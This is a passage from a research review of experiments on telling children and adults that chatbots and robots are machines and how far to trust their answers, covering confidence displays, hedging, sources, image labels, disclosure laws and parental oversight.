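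| *Transparent robots*, 276 children | The robot is a machine without human psychological capacities | Robot | Lower | Lower | Lower |

Anthropomorphism fell in all three experiments, but trust fell in only two, so making a machine seem less human does not always make children trust it less. Closeness fell only in the largest experiment. That may be because the robot's own words had more effect than an adult's, or because the larger sample made it possible to detect a modest change that the other experiments missed.

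Briefer disclosures seem to have less effect. In *Effects of Framing a Robot as a Social Agent*, researchers introduced a robot to young children as either a social being or a machine before a ten-minute game. The two groups differed only subtly in where they looked, though more parents in the social group said their child had been talkative and less shy. Van Straten and colleagues also cite studies in which children watched someone program or control a robot and still credited it with feelings or free will. They think the children in those studies were shown how the robot worked but not told which mental abilities it lacked.

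### Trusting a robot with a secret

The 2020 questionnaire asked whether Nao was honest and trustworthy, and whether it could keep a secret. It did not ask whether Nao was right about anything, and Nao made few factual claims that a child could have doubted. Children may judge a robot's honesty and its accuracy separately. *Technological and interpersonal trust in child-robot interaction* reports that children distinguish between trusting a robot as technology and trusting it as they would a person, although some gave its technological properties as a reason for trusting it in the second way. A child who thinks Nao is less honest may therefore still believe what it says about dinosaurs.

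At least with secrets, the children's trust may have been misplaced, because a child who told the 2020 robot a secret would also have been telling the assistant who was controlling it. The experimenter's remarks about plastic and wires gave the children no hint of this. The children who saw the operator in the later experiment had a much better reason to be careful, yet their trust did not fall. If the researchers also asked about secrets in that experiment, children grew wary when they heard that the robot had no feelings but not when they saw that someone else was controlling it.

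None of these experiments shows that disclosure helped children judge what to trust, because none measured how often the children accepted right and wrong answers. Children also kept most of their trust after disclosure. Those who heard all 14 explanations still rated it at 3.89 out of 5. The University of Amsterdam (2021) quoted van Straten's conclusion that children may see robots as potential friends whatever they know about the robots' limitations.

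### A warm chatbot and a plain one

Adolescents talk to chatbots far more often than to robots. In *I am here for you* (2025), Kim, Xie and Yang report an online experiment with 284 American adolescents aged 11 to 15, each with a parent. Everyone read two conversations in random order. In both, a student complains that a project group ignored their ideas.

In the relational style, the chatbot says "I care, and I'm always here to listen to you, anytime" and tells the student it is proud of them. In the transparent style, it says that AI does not experience feelings, then talks about what "many students" feel and what research has found. Both chatbots encourage the student to raise the matter with the group. The adolescents rated each from 1 to 5.

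| Rating | Relational | Transparent | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-likeness | 4.03 | 3.30 | 0.018 |
| Likability | 4.39 | 3.78 | 0.040 |
| Trust | 3.95 | 3.64 | 0.021 |
| Emotional closeness | 3.62 | 2.83 | 0.250 |
| Helpfulness | 4.29 | 3.88 | 0.011 |

The differences were statistically reliable for every measure except helpfulness, and Kim and colleagues conclude that the adolescents found the two styles about equally helpful. This conclusion seems too favorable to the transparent style, because the gap in helpfulness (0.41 points) was larger than the gap in trust (0.31). The effect sizes are also hard to compare. Similar gaps in human-likeness and closeness have very different effect sizes, perhaps because the researchers adjusted their tests for characteristics such as age and gender.

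The finding about trust is the least secure of the positive results. Kim and colleagues repeated their analyses controlling for factors such as how often an adolescent used ChatGPT, and report that the differences in human-likeness, likability and closeness held up, but they do not mention trust among these.

Among adolescents who expressed a preference, 67% chose the relational chatbot, 14% chose the transparent one and 19% liked both equally. Another 27 adolescents did not want to talk to either. Parents choosing for their child picked the transparent chatbot more often, at 29%, but 53% still preferred the relational one. Parents who worry about chatbots posing as friends may still like the friendly one when they see the two side by side.

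Adolescents who preferred the relational style reported more stress and anxiety than those who preferred the transparent style, and their parents reported poorer family relationships. Kim and colleagues conclude that the relational style appeals especially to vulnerable adolescents, but the anxiety scores seem to support only a weaker conclusion. On a scale where 50 is average, adolescents who preferred the relational style scored 51, so they were about as anxious as adolescents in general. The group that preferred the transparent style had only about 35 members and scored 45, which is less anxious than average.

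The experiment also cannot isolate the effect of disclosure, because the two chatbots differed greatly in style as well. The transparent one mentions only once that AI has no feelings. Otherwise it is just less warm, and it answers a hurt student with generalities about students. To separate the effects, researchers would need a third chatbot that was as warm as the other one but open about being a machine. It could say that the student's ideas deserved a hearing without claiming to be proud.

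Both chatbots gave the same sensible advice, so trusting the relational one more was not a mistake in this case. It would have been a mistake if that chatbot had said "I've got your back" and then given bad advice, but Kim and colleagues did not include any.

### "I," "the system" and a voice

Designers can also make a chatbot seem less like a person without telling users that it isn't one, for example by not letting it call itself "I". In *Believing Anthropomorphism* (2024), Cohn, Olanubi and colleagues tested this with 2,165 American adults aged 18 to 90. The participants used an imitation language model that called itself either "I" or "the system" and displayed its answers with or without speaking them aloud.

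The voice made a more consistent difference than the pronoun. Participants who heard the answers as well as reading them thought the system was more human-like and its information more accurate. Using "I" made the information seem more accurate and less risky in only one of the contexts that the researchers tested.

In a later experiment with 1,530 adults, Cohn, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Generational differences in anthropomorphism and trust calibration for large language models*, again found that speech raised both perceived human-likeness and perceived accuracy, while the use of "I" had no general effect. Hearing a sentence read aloud is not evidence that it is true, so any extra belief that comes from the voice is unwarranted. That extra belief leads to over-trust when the sentence is false, but it may correct under-trust when a suspicious listener hears something true.

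The 2026 experiment also compared four generations. The youngest adults, aged 18 to 26, found the system less human-like, less competent and less conscious than older adults did. They also trusted it less and rated its answers as less accurate. This goes against the common assumption that people who grow up with a technology are the most credulous about it. The result is limited evidence about children, and the differences between generations may come from age, education or the technology people grew up with.

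The youngest adults trusted the system less, but they were not more careful about everything. They were more likely than others to say they would check an answer about cooking, while those aged 58 to 78 were more likely to say they would check one about medication or health disorders. A wrong answer about medication can do far more harm than a bad recipe, so the older group may have been most careful where mistakes do the most harm, even though it trusted the system more. People may also check answers on topics that affect them, and older people take more medicines.

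The effects of the voice and the pronoun were similar across all four generations. If children respond as adults do, a talking tutor's friendly voice would influence them more than its use of "I", so removing only the pronoun would leave the stronger influence in place.

### A machine in the introduction, a person in the conversation

Users also hear about chatbots from other people, including teachers and advertisers. Chen and colleagues found that a video presenting language models as companions made adults see more of a mind in them. The effect was about as strong when they repeated the experiment nine months later.

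The videos made little difference to reliance overall. Participants in all four groups, including the one that saw no video, agreed with between 74% and 77% of the fictitious system's answers. The machine video made its viewers only slightly more cautious about answers that contradicted themselves. They agreed with 57% of these, compared with 62% for the participants as a whole. Besides reminding viewers that the system is a machine, that video explained how a language model generates text.

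Using the system itself lowered people's ratings of the cognitive abilities of language models. Among people who had seen the companion video, those who had first answered factual questions with the system's help rated these abilities at 5.41 on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.83 among those who had not. Chen and colleagues found a similar drop after the tool video. The effect resembles, in milder form, what happened to the girls who saw ChatGPT get a multiplication wrong. Showing users a few poor answers may do as much to correct an overestimate of a chatbot as telling them what it is.

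A much larger experiment varied how human the chatbot seemed. In *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (2025), Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues had 2,400 adults in Brazil, Egypt, Germany, India, Japan and the United States chat in their own language with versions of GPT-4o. The researchers told all of them they were talking to an AI. The most human-like version had a name such as Alex, a human emoji, an informal tone and a varying response speed. It was also warm and asked friendly follow-up questions. The least human-like version had a robot emoji and stuck to the facts.

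Participants then played a trust game, in which a player chooses how many of 100 points to give a partner and depends on the partner's goodwill to get something back. Compared with the least human-like version, people rated the most human-like version about 0.4 points more human-like on a five-point scale, but gave it no more points in the game. The study was large enough to rule out all but a small difference in points given. People wrote more to the most human-like version, which also wrote more to them.

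The human-like version seemed no more intelligent or competent than the other, which Schimmelpfennig and colleagues suggest is why trust did not rise. That fits what Kadambi and colleagues found about competence and trust. However, the trust game measures whether people expect generosity, and someone who keeps their points might still believe everything the chatbot says about vitamins. The conversations were also about everyday subjects such as food, so people had little reason to depend on the chatbot.

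Some results differed from the average in particular countries. Brazilians who talked to a human-like version reported more trust in it. Japanese participants reported less trust in the version that had the human name and manner without the warmth. Only about 100 people used each version in each country, so these results need repeating before anyone uses them to design chatbots for specific countries.

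An earlier part of the same project raises a more basic problem for identity disclosure. It involved 1,100 adults in ten countries, who also knew they were talking to a chatbot. Afterwards, 68% rated it as at least somewhat human-like, and 75% as at least somewhat conscious. But when asked what had made it seem human or not, fewer than 0.5% mentioned consciousness. Many more mentioned how the conversation flowed (32%), whether the chatbot understood their point of view (24%) and how fast it replied (23%). A notice that the chatbot has no feelings addresses something few of these users mentioned, and doesn't change how the conversation flows.

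### Disclaimers within a conversation

*COMPANIONSIM* (2026), by Anthis, Díaz and Shelby, tested the effect of a disclaimer in the middle of a conversation. The researchers had a language model write 2,240 short conversations, playing both the user and the chatbot. In most of them, the chatbot behaved like a companion in one of 13 ways, such as claiming to have emotions or calling the user "my darling." In others, it pointed out that it was an AI, dismissed the user's feelings or simply answered. Adults rated the chatbots without knowing that the users were not real.

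The 628 Americans in the first study found the chatbots with disclaimers less likable than the ones that simply answered, and were less willing to rely on them for information. But companion-like behaviour also lowered both ratings. In a second study with 3,646 people in four countries, it slightly reduced every kind of trust the researchers measured, as well as likability and human-likeness. Ratings fell most consistently when the chatbot claimed a relationship with the user.

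A chatbot can lose some of users' trust by reminding them that it is a machine or by pretending to be their romantic partner. In both cases, it talks about itself when the user may have asked about something else. A disclaimer would be more natural in reply to a question about the chatbot, but Anthis and colleagues left such conversations out of their main analysis.

Their results seem to conflict with those of Kim and colleagues, whose adolescents liked the relational chatbot better. Participants in both studies read other people's conversations, so that cannot explain the difference, but their ages and the situations in the conversations differed. A hurt student might welcome "I care," but few people who ask a factual question, such as which city in Spain is the oldest, want to hear about the chatbot's sister. In the American study, the companion-like behaviour put off women and older people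 more than men and younger people, which suggests that adults' reactions are a poor guide to what will appeal to a 12-year-old.

### What the rules require

Lawmakers have chosen different forms of disclosure. New York's law, as Campos-Castillo describes it in an interview with Higley (2026), *Ask the expert*, requires companion chatbots to remind users at least every three hours that they are not dealing with a person and that the companion "is unable to feel human emotion." California passed a similar law, Senate Bill 243, in October 2025, but its rules focus more narrowly on minors. As signed, it requires operators to tell users they know to be minors that they are dealing with AI. In a continuing conversation, operators must also remind these users at least every three hours that the chatbot is not human and that they should take a break.

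Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act covers more systems but requires less. As adopted in 2024, it applies from 2 August 2026 and requires providers to design systems that interact directly with people so that those people learn they are dealing with AI no later than their first interaction. Providers need not repeat the information, or give it at all where the fact would be obvious to a person who is reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect, a standard few six-year-olds meet. Under a recital, which explains the law but creates no duty of its own, providers should take account of people who are vulnerable because of their age if the system is meant for them too.

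England's Department for Education has tried to control the style instead. According to *Should an AI tutor for kids say "I"?* (Hills and Henkel, 2026), the department asks in its guidance that conversational learning tools for pupils avoid calling themselves "I", because it is concerned that children will form unhealthy relationships with chatbots. The guidance, which also covers monitoring, is not a statute like the other two.

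| Rule | Who must hear what | Closest evidence |
|---|---|---|
| California, Senate Bill 243 | Known minors: that the companion is AI, with a reminder every three hours | *Transparent robots*: one session with a robot lowered closeness and trust |
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | Anyone to whom it is not obvious: that the system is AI | Schimmelpfennig and colleagues: most people who knew this still found the chatbot human-like |
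| England's guidance | Pupils: no "I" from a learning tool | Cohn and colleagues: "I" mattered to adults in only one context |

England's rule about "I" has the least experimental support of the three. Hills and Henkel doubt that rules about wording address the underlying safety concerns, and point to the 2026 experiment on pronouns and voices. They also cite a study in which users fared no worse with a more expressive voice than with text, but how much they used the chatbot did matter. Both studies were of adults. A five-year-old who is still learning what "I" refers to when a machine uses it could react differently, and the rule is easy to follow. It would do harm mainly if a school took the missing pronoun as proof that a tutor was safe.

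Article 50 serves people's interest in knowing whether they are talking to a person, an interest that does not depend on trust. In Ying Xu's work, children often could not tell from spoken answers alone. A single notice at the start can correct that confusion. It does much less for people who already know that the chatbot is not a person, and the American laws mostly concern those people.

### Can reminders do harm?

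In February 2026 the public health researcher Linnea Laestadius and the media researcher Celeste Campos-Castillo argued in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* that repeatedly reminding people that a chatbot is not human may be ineffective or harmful. UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* summarizes their case. They cite several studies in which people who had grown attached to a chatbot already knew it was not human, and reminders will not prevent attachment if forgetting this does not cause it.

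Reminding users that a chatbot is not human might even strengthen their attachment to it. People often confide in a chatbot because it is not human, and so will not judge them or tell others. Marika, the 16-year-old in Poland, gave much the same reason. Research on relationships has found that confiding in someone makes people feel closer to them, so a reminder could encourage users to reveal more and become more attached as a result.

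Laestadius and Campos-Castillo also fear that reminders will distress people who have nobody else. Some users draw comfort from a chatbot but are sad that it is not a person, and a notice every few hours would keep renewing that sadness. In the worst case, they warn, a user in despair might want to leave this reality to join the chatbot. They mention a young person who died by suicide after expressing such a wish in a final message.

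California's three-hour interval between reminders makes this concern more pressing, because most of the repeated reminders would go to the heaviest users, who are probably also the most likely to be attached and alone. A teenager who chats for 40 minutes each evening would never see a repeated reminder, while one who talks to a companion chatbot all night would see several.

The best reply is that the argument for harm has as little direct evidence as the argument for reminders. Reminders may still affect attached users who know what a chatbot is, just as warnings on packets may still affect smokers who know the risks, because people don't always have in mind what they know. The adults in Volpato and colleagues' diary study knew what AI is but seemed to lose sight of it while chatting. In *Transparent robots*, researchers assigned disclosure at random, and the children who heard it felt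 less close to the robot. Those children met an unfamiliar machine once, rather than using a companion for months, but the experiment provides evidence of a causal effect in children, which the studies of attached users do not.

We also can't tell from one tragic message whether a reminder would have made things worse, or how often that might happen. That risk has to be weighed against the chance that a reminder will interrupt a harmful conversation. California's version tells minors to take a break, which could help even those who never thought the chatbot was human.

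This reply is more convincing for a child who is still working out what a chatbot is than for a lonely teenager who knows what it is and talks to it anyway. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo, who do not oppose all reminders, want researchers to find out how to word them, when to send them and when to hold them back. Researchers could randomly assign users of companion chatbots to different reminders and record their distress, their attachment and how much they confide. They would need to take care, because a bad reminder could hurt the users who matter most.

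They should also record what users believe, because the required wording concerns the chatbot's feelings, which are often irrelevant. Kathy, the 17-year-old in Malta who asked a chatbot about chest pain, would have learned from New York's reminder that it could not feel human emotion, but she needed to know that it could not examine her.

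## Telling users how far to believe an answer or a picture: experiments on reliability disclosure

Reliability disclosure tells users how far to believe a particular output, or helps them check it. For example, the chatbot that reassured Kathy about her chest pain could have added that it was only guessing, or linked to a health service's advice on when to see a doctor.

Designers can do this in several ways, and each one suits a different mistaken belief.

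| Design | What the user sees | Mistaken belief it should correct |
|---|---|---|
| Worded doubt | "I'm not sure, but..." | A fluent answer must be a known fact |
| Numerical confidence | "70% sure," or a bar | All of the system's answers are equally good |
| Sources | Links to the pages behind an answer | The system has compared the sources, so nobody else needs to |
| Visible reasoning | Steps leading to the answer | A plausible answer must have good reasons behind it |
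| A second model's check | Another model's comments on each claim | One system's answer is enough |
| Label or provenance mark | "AI-generated," or a record of where a picture came from | A realistic picture shows a real event |

LUMI, the platform on which children built their own chatbots, offered most of these aids. Children saw the model's reasoning and a confidence bar from 0 to 100 next to each answer, and they could send the answer to a second model for a fact-check. The bar was separate from the slider that set how confident the chatbot sounded, so that children could notice when the chatbot sounded sure but the bar was low. But Ozturk and colleagues did not compare children with and without these aids, so their study does not show whether the aids improved judgment.

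### When a confidence statement is worth having

A confidence statement helps only if it tracks accuracy, which researchers check in two ways. A system is well calibrated if, for example, about 70% of the answers it marks as 70% certain are right. It discriminates well if it gives higher confidence to its right answers than to its wrong ones.

Confidence ratings can be well calibrated without helping a child tell right answers from wrong ones, and poorly calibrated ratings can still help. Suppose a chatbot is right 80 times in 100 and marks every answer "80% sure." Its ratings are perfectly calibrated, but the child can't use them to decide which 20 answers to reject. Another chatbot might mark all its right answers "70% sure" and all its wrong ones "60% sure." These ratings are badly calibrated, but a child who worked out the pattern could use them to sort the answers perfectly.

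The probabilities a language model assigns to its answers can be too high overall and also poor at separating right answers from wrong ones. *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) studied a puzzle game in which an AI has to pick out the piece a person describes. GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model, chose correctly 53% of the time, but the probabilities it assigned to its choices averaged 97%. Rescaling the probabilities lowered their average to 53% but did not make them any better at separating right choices from wrong ones. When the researchers put similar-looking pieces on the board, the share of errors rose from 19% to 50%, while the uncertainty the model reported hardly changed.

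Words express probability less precisely than numbers do. In *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty*, Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues (2025) report that people use and understand "possible" to mean anything from a 17% to an 89% chance. They also tested five commercial language models and found calibration errors of up to 44%. Confident wording went with right answers in some cases but with wrong ones in others, where a child who believed the confident sentences would have done worse than one who ignored the wording.

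### Doubt in the right and the wrong places

Poelitz and colleagues also tested how people respond to such signals. They showed 210 adults in the UK recorded conversations from the puzzle game and asked whether they would accept the AI's choice of piece. The AI was right only about 36% of the time. Some participants read the AI's original messages, while others got extra information.

The last two columns of the table show how many decisions out of 100 are correct, meaning that people accept a right choice by the AI or do not accept a wrong one. The first of these columns is for an AI that is right 36 times in 100, as in the experiment. The second is for an AI that is right 80 times in 100, assuming that people accept its choices at the same rates as in the experiment.

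| What participants had | Right choices accepted | Wrong choices accepted | Correct decisions (AI right 36 times) | Correct decisions (AI right 80 times) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original message | 79% | 78% | 42 | 68 |
| Message and precise description of the piece | 79% | 57% | 56 | 71 |
| The same, with doubt on about half of the wrong choices | 74% | 36% | 67 | 72 |
| The same, with doubt wherever the model's reported uncertainty was high | 60% | 50% | 54 | 58 |
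| Original message and a view of the board | 65% | 30% | 68 | 66 |

People who saw only the original messages could not tell right choices from wrong ones. The description helped even though it expressed no doubt, because people could compare it with the instruction the AI had received. Adding doubt to wrong choices helped even more, but the researchers decided where to add it by using an answer key, which a real chatbot would not have.

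When the model's own uncertainty determined which choices were presented as doubtful, people accepted only 60% of the right ones. In these conversations, that uncertainty predicted errors no better than chance, so it often cast doubt on right choices. With a more accurate AI, one that was right 80 times in 100, people would make about ten fewer correct decisions per 100 than with the original messages alone.

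That estimate is rough, since people might accept more of an AI's choices if it were usually right. Participants who did not accept a choice could also ask the AI to explain it, which does less harm than rejecting correct help.

### Doubt about every answer

A designer who cannot predict which answers will be wrong may decide to express doubt about all of them. *I'm Not Sure, But…* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which first-person doubt made adults less confident in a system and less inclined to agree with it, but more accurate, apparently because they relied less on its wrong answers. Impersonal doubt, such as "It's not clear, but...", had weaker effects that could have been due to chance.

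This finding complicates England's guidance that learning tools should avoid calling themselves "I." A tool that follows this guidance would have to express doubt impersonally, which may be less effective.

*Supporting Learners' Use of Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested a science and mathematics chatbot that always expressed uncertainty. Learners adopted fewer of its wrong answers, but the effects on learning were mixed. The paper concludes that the uncertainty signal needs to be more credible and that learners who stop using the chatbot need help to stay engaged. Both problems are to be expected when a chatbot sounds equally unsure about everything.

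The researchers also tested a chatbot that gave shorter answers. Learners became better at spotting logical errors but did not consult other sources more often. The Stevens Institute of Technology reports that in an earlier study by the team, learners had only about a 15% chance of reporting a chatbot's error, even though they had tools for checking and could earn a small bonus.

Ozturk and colleagues cite the 2026 study when discussing children, but its learners were probably adults. The study's lead researcher wrote a dissertation about adult learners, *Towards the effective and responsible use of imperfect NLP-generated learning content* (Li, 2025).

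The best recent test with children took place at a secondary school in Tokyo. For *Warning About AI Fallibility Increases Help-Seeking in an Intelligent Tutoring System*, Nagashima, Hladký and Rief (2026) had 252 pupils aged 12 and 13 practise algebra with a tutoring program in which a cartoon fox called Maddox gave hints. Some pupils were shown a message three times saying that Maddox could make mistakes and that they should think critically about his guidance. The others saw a message asking them only to read his messages carefully.

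The pupils who saw the warning asked for more hints, averaging 1.09 per step compared with 0.75 in the other group. The study found no detectable difference between the groups in errors or time taken. Class cancellations kept many pupils from taking the final test, so the effect on learning is unknown.

Pupils asked Maddox for more help after hearing that he might be wrong, which is odd. Nagashima and colleagues suggest that they may have wanted to clarify hints they doubted, or that the warning made them less sure of themselves. Either way, asking Maddox again is not an independent check. The researchers had written all the hints in advance, and none contained errors, so a pupil who rejected one would have been trusting the tutor too little. The study recorded how many hints pupils requested but not whether they believed them, and it can't show whether the warning would have helped them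 catch a false hint.

### How young children hear hesitation

Younger children may instead take "I'm not sure" as a reason to learn from someone else. *Do children interpret informants' confidence as person-specific or situational?*, a study of four- and five-year-olds, builds on earlier research in which young children preferred to learn from a confident person rather than a hesitant one. This preference makes sense with people, because someone who says "um, maybe a whale?" is less likely to know the animal than someone who says "a whale." But it could also lead children to prefer a chatbot that is always confident over one that admits what it does not know.

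To judge hesitation well, a child must consider whether the speaker has good reason to be sure. *Children's understanding of when a person's confidence and hesitancy is a cue to their credibility* examined whether children do this. When the speakers were informed, children generally preferred to learn from the one who had sounded confident. A chatbot that hesitates over a correct answer could likewise lose a child's trust.

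Avoiding every possible mistake does not necessarily earn children's trust either. In *The Quantity‐Competence Presumption*, children heard one character make statements that were true by definition but told them nothing, and another give real information that they couldn't check. By age five, children consistently preferred to ask and believe the informative character. A chatbot that qualifies its answers until they can't be wrong may therefore lose young users to one that makes bold claims.

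Children who have no second speaker to turn to may give too little weight to a speaker's doubt. Plate, Shutts and colleagues (2021) had children aged four to nine search for rewards using advice that varied in reliability. The children tended to trust the advice more than they should have, even after preschool age, and particularly when its reliability was uncertain. A six-year-old alone with a chatbot might accept even a hesitantly worded answer.

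These experiments suggest that designers should have a chatbot tell a young child what to do when it is unsure, for example by proposing to look the answer up together, instead of relying on a hesitant tone. However, the experiments did not test chatbots that express doubt.

### Confident wording in different languages

Even adults respond to the same words differently in different languages. For *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) recruited 45 bilingual adults each for French, German and Japanese. Participants saw hard geography questions in English and in their other language, with only the opening words of an AI's reply, such as "I think it's...". They chose whether to rely on the reply or look up the answer themselves.

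The researchers separately measured how often language models used strong wording, such as "I am 100% sure," for wrong answers to exam questions. To estimate the risk of over-reliance, they multiplied this error rate by how often people relied on strong wording. The table gives their figures for GPT-4o, and the last two columns are calculated from those figures. The last column adds the right answers people would accept to the wrong ones they would look up.

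| Language | People relied on strong wording | Strongly worded answers that were wrong | Wrong answers accepted, per 100 | Right answers looked up, per 100 | Correct decisions, per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 66% | 11% | 7 | 30 | 63 |
| French | 55% | 16% | 9 | 38 | 53 |
| German | 62% | 15% | 10 | 32 | 58 |
| Japanese | 79% | 15% | 12 | 18 | 70 |

Japanese has the highest risk of over-reliance but also the most correct decisions, because participants would look up fewer answers that were already right. Looking up a right answer only wastes time, though, so a user asking about medicine might still prefer the French pattern.

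The experiment calculated the risk that people would accept a wrong answer by combining their reactions to geography questions with 2024 models' error rates on other questions. It did not observe anyone accepting one. The language comparison is more reliable because the same people answered in both languages. They relied more on Japanese replies than on English ones, even when the wording expressed doubt. Models hedged more in Japanese, but users took the hedges less seriously. A word-for-word translation of an English warning may therefore not convey the same amount of doubt.

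Earlier research that Rathi and colleagues describe also found that people rely even more on plain answers that express neither confidence nor doubt than on strongly worded ones, so people can trust a chatbot too much even when it doesn't sound confident.

### Learning what a number means

Users may be able to correct for misleading confidence if they see enough results. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) had 200 adults judge 50 answers from an AI that supposedly identified the most common colour among moving dots. The colours were equally common, so participants could only go by the AI's stated confidence. After each judgment, they learned whether they had been right.

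Half of the AI's answers were right, so accepting right answers and rejecting wrong ones counted equally toward a participant's score. Between the first ten and the last ten answers, scores rose from 62% to 86% when the AI's confidence numbers were reasonable. They rose about as high when the AI was overconfident (from 55% to 87%) or underconfident (from 62% to 88%). With reasonable numbers, both under-trust and over-trust fell, as participants accepted more of the right answers by the end (90%, up from 72%) and fewer of the wrong ones (18%, down from 48%).

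Li and Steyvers describe this learning with an equation:

log(v / (1 − v)) = b + w × log(c / (1 − c))

Here c is the AI's stated confidence, v is how likely the participant thinks the AI is to be right, b is baseline trust, and w is how strongly the participant responds to changes in the stated number. Someone with b = 0 and w = 1 takes every number at face value. Participants began at about b = 0.60 and w = 0.69, so they treated "50%" as about 65% and "10%" as about 29%.

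After each answer, the model compares v with the result (1 if the AI was right, 0 if it was wrong) and adjusts b and w in proportion to the difference. If the AI says "90%" and is wrong, both fall, so the participant trusts the AI less in general and gives less weight to high numbers.

A fourth group saw reversed confidence numbers, so high confidence usually meant a wrong answer. Their average score rose from 42% to 69%, but 44% of them still scored 60% or lower over the last 20 answers, compared with fewer than 15% of participants in the other groups. Ulmer and colleagues found models whose confident wording was associated with wrong answers, and many users might never learn to treat such wording as a sign of error.

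The task was also much easier to learn from than ordinary use. Apart from the reversal, the numbers separated right answers from wrong ones so well that a perfect observer could have scored 97%. Participants got immediate feedback, whereas a child who asks a chatbot about volcanoes may never find out the answer was wrong. Children too young to understand percentages would have even more trouble.

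### Sources, working and a second opinion

A link lets users check an answer for themselves, but it can also reassure people who never open it. Pattern Playground's *Expressed uncertainty*, a guide to interface design, summarises Haiwen Li and Sinan Aral's 2025 experiment on AI search, in which made-up citations raised trust in wrong answers, while highlighting uncertainty lowered it.

Displayed reasoning can mislead in the same way, as it did some of the girls in Solyst and colleagues' workshops. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) measured how often adults notice errors in such reasoning. Each of 800 participants saw a picture, a moral scenario and an AI's reasoning about whether the behaviour was acceptable. Some of the reasoning was sound, while some left out a step, contradicted itself or included an invented detail. The last column shows how many participants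 missed the error and also rated their agreement with the verdict or their trust in the system at least 5 out of 7.

| Reasoning | Participants who reported an error | Missed the error and relied heavily |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | 15.5% | – |
| Missing step | 39.4% | 27.5% |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 14.5% |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 13.0% |

Missing steps were the hardest errors to notice, presumably because there is nothing on the page to see. They were also the most common error in the reasoning of six models the researchers examined.

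The last column shows how often showing the reasoning fails as a safeguard, and the 15.5% reflects the opposite error, when people find fault with sound reasoning. The column does not measure how many people ended up with a false belief, because the researchers attached both right and wrong verdicts to the faulty reasoning, and participants could agree with a verdict for reasons of their own.

Participants were also less likely to report an error when the reasoning sounded confident (41%) than when the wording was neutral (47%) or hedged (50%). Tone hardly changed their agreement or trust. The percentages seem to include the sound explanations, so confident wording may have prevented a few false alarms as well as hiding real errors.

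A second model can look for errors that a person misses. Park and colleagues gave the same task to six models, which caught 70% to 94% of contradictions and 50% to 88% of invented details, but only 30% to 68% of missing steps. Newer models would probably do better, but any checker involves a trade-off between missed errors and false alarms. When its instructions listed the types of error, the checker caught 79% of missing steps and wrongly flagged 20% of sound explanations. Instructions to concentrate on missing steps raised those figures to 90% and 50%.

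Suppose 80 of 100 explanations are sound and 20 have a missing step. The first set of instructions would lead to about 80 correct verdicts and the second to 58. With the second set, the checker is stricter and would catch two more errors, but it would also cast doubt on 24 more of the sound explanations, so a child who relied on it would soon reject a lot of good help.

### Labels and provenance marks on pictures

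A visible label identifies a picture as made by AI, while a provenance mark records where the file came from. Content Credentials, for example, attach a signed history to a file, and Google's SynthID hides a pattern in the picture that software can detect. A child benefits from such marks only if an app checks them and displays the result. A screenshot usually doesn't keep the attached history, so a picture without one may be a photograph or a generated image.

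In *Labeling AI-Generated Media Online*, Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues tested several labels for AI-generated visual posts on more than 7,500 Americans. Every label made people believe the posts' claims less. Labels that said only that AI had made the content had little effect on whether people intended to share or otherwise engage with it, while warnings that it might mislead had a larger effect.

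An "AI-generated" label doesn't show whether a claim is false. A generated diagram of a volcano, for example, may be accurate. Altay and Gilardi (2024) tested the label on news headlines with almost 5,000 American and British participants, and found that people rated both true and false headlines as less accurate when they carried it. If pictures work the same way, labels will make some people reject accurate illustrations.

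Labels can also make people believe unlabeled items more. Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020) called this the implied truth effect. When they put warnings on some false headlines, people rated the headlines without warnings as more accurate than did people who saw no warnings. The experiment tested news headlines, but the same reasoning applies to pictures, since viewers may assume that somebody has checked a picture that has no label.

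Some of this extra belief is justified. If a set contains 50 photographs and 50 generated pictures, and 30 of the generated ones are labeled, then 50 of the 70 unlabeled pictures are photographs. An unlabeled picture therefore has a 71% chance of being real, up from 50% without any labels. Viewers who treat that 71% as certainty will accept the 20 unlabeled generated pictures as real. If only five of the generated pictures were labeled, the chance would rise to just 53%, and a missing label would be very weak evidence that a picture is real.

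All three studies tested adults. The six- to ten-year-olds who did no better than guessing at telling AI-made content from human work have little ability to judge for themselves, so labels might help them more. A missing label might also mislead them more easily. Pennycook and colleagues found that the implied truth effect disappeared when they also marked some true headlines as verified. Marking authentic photographs as well as generated pictures might have the same effect for children, if they understood that an unmarked picture could be either.

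## Adult oversight: shared use, parental controls and alerts

A child who sees a label or a confidence figure must still judge the answer alone. With adult oversight, a parent, teacher or other adult sees, limits or joins in the child's use. The adult may change what the child believes about the system, stop the child from relying on a particular answer, or reduce the harm once the child has relied on a bad one. Most tools that AI companies now offer parents limit use or respond to a crisis, and few help a child recognize a wrong answer.

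### Telling stories with a red panda

The simplest form of oversight is for an adult to use the AI with the child. In *Young children's anthropomorphism of an AI chatbot* (Kim, Chin and colleagues, 2025), 23 American children aged five and six made up stories with an AI character, with a parent, and with both together. The character, Fluffo, was an animated red panda that ran on GPT-4, an older OpenAI model. Fluffo greeted each child by name, asked about the story and retold it using the child's ideas. A researcher checked every reply before the program spoke it.

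After all three sessions, the children answered yes/no questions about what Fluffo and their parent could do. The table gives the average number of "yes" answers out of five.

| Kind of ability | Fluffo | Parent |
|---|---|---|
| Perceiving, such as seeing and hearing | 4.00 | 4.95 |
| Feeling, such as being happy or sad | 3.57 | 4.86 |
| Imagining, such as pretending and joking | 3.71 | 4.57 |
| Knowing, such as understanding and learning | 4.44 | 4.85 |

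Fluffo's scores are high, but young children tend to answer yes to questions. The researchers had also introduced Fluffo as someone who lived in the nearby mountains, so a child who said that Fluffo could see may have meant the red panda in the story rather than the program.

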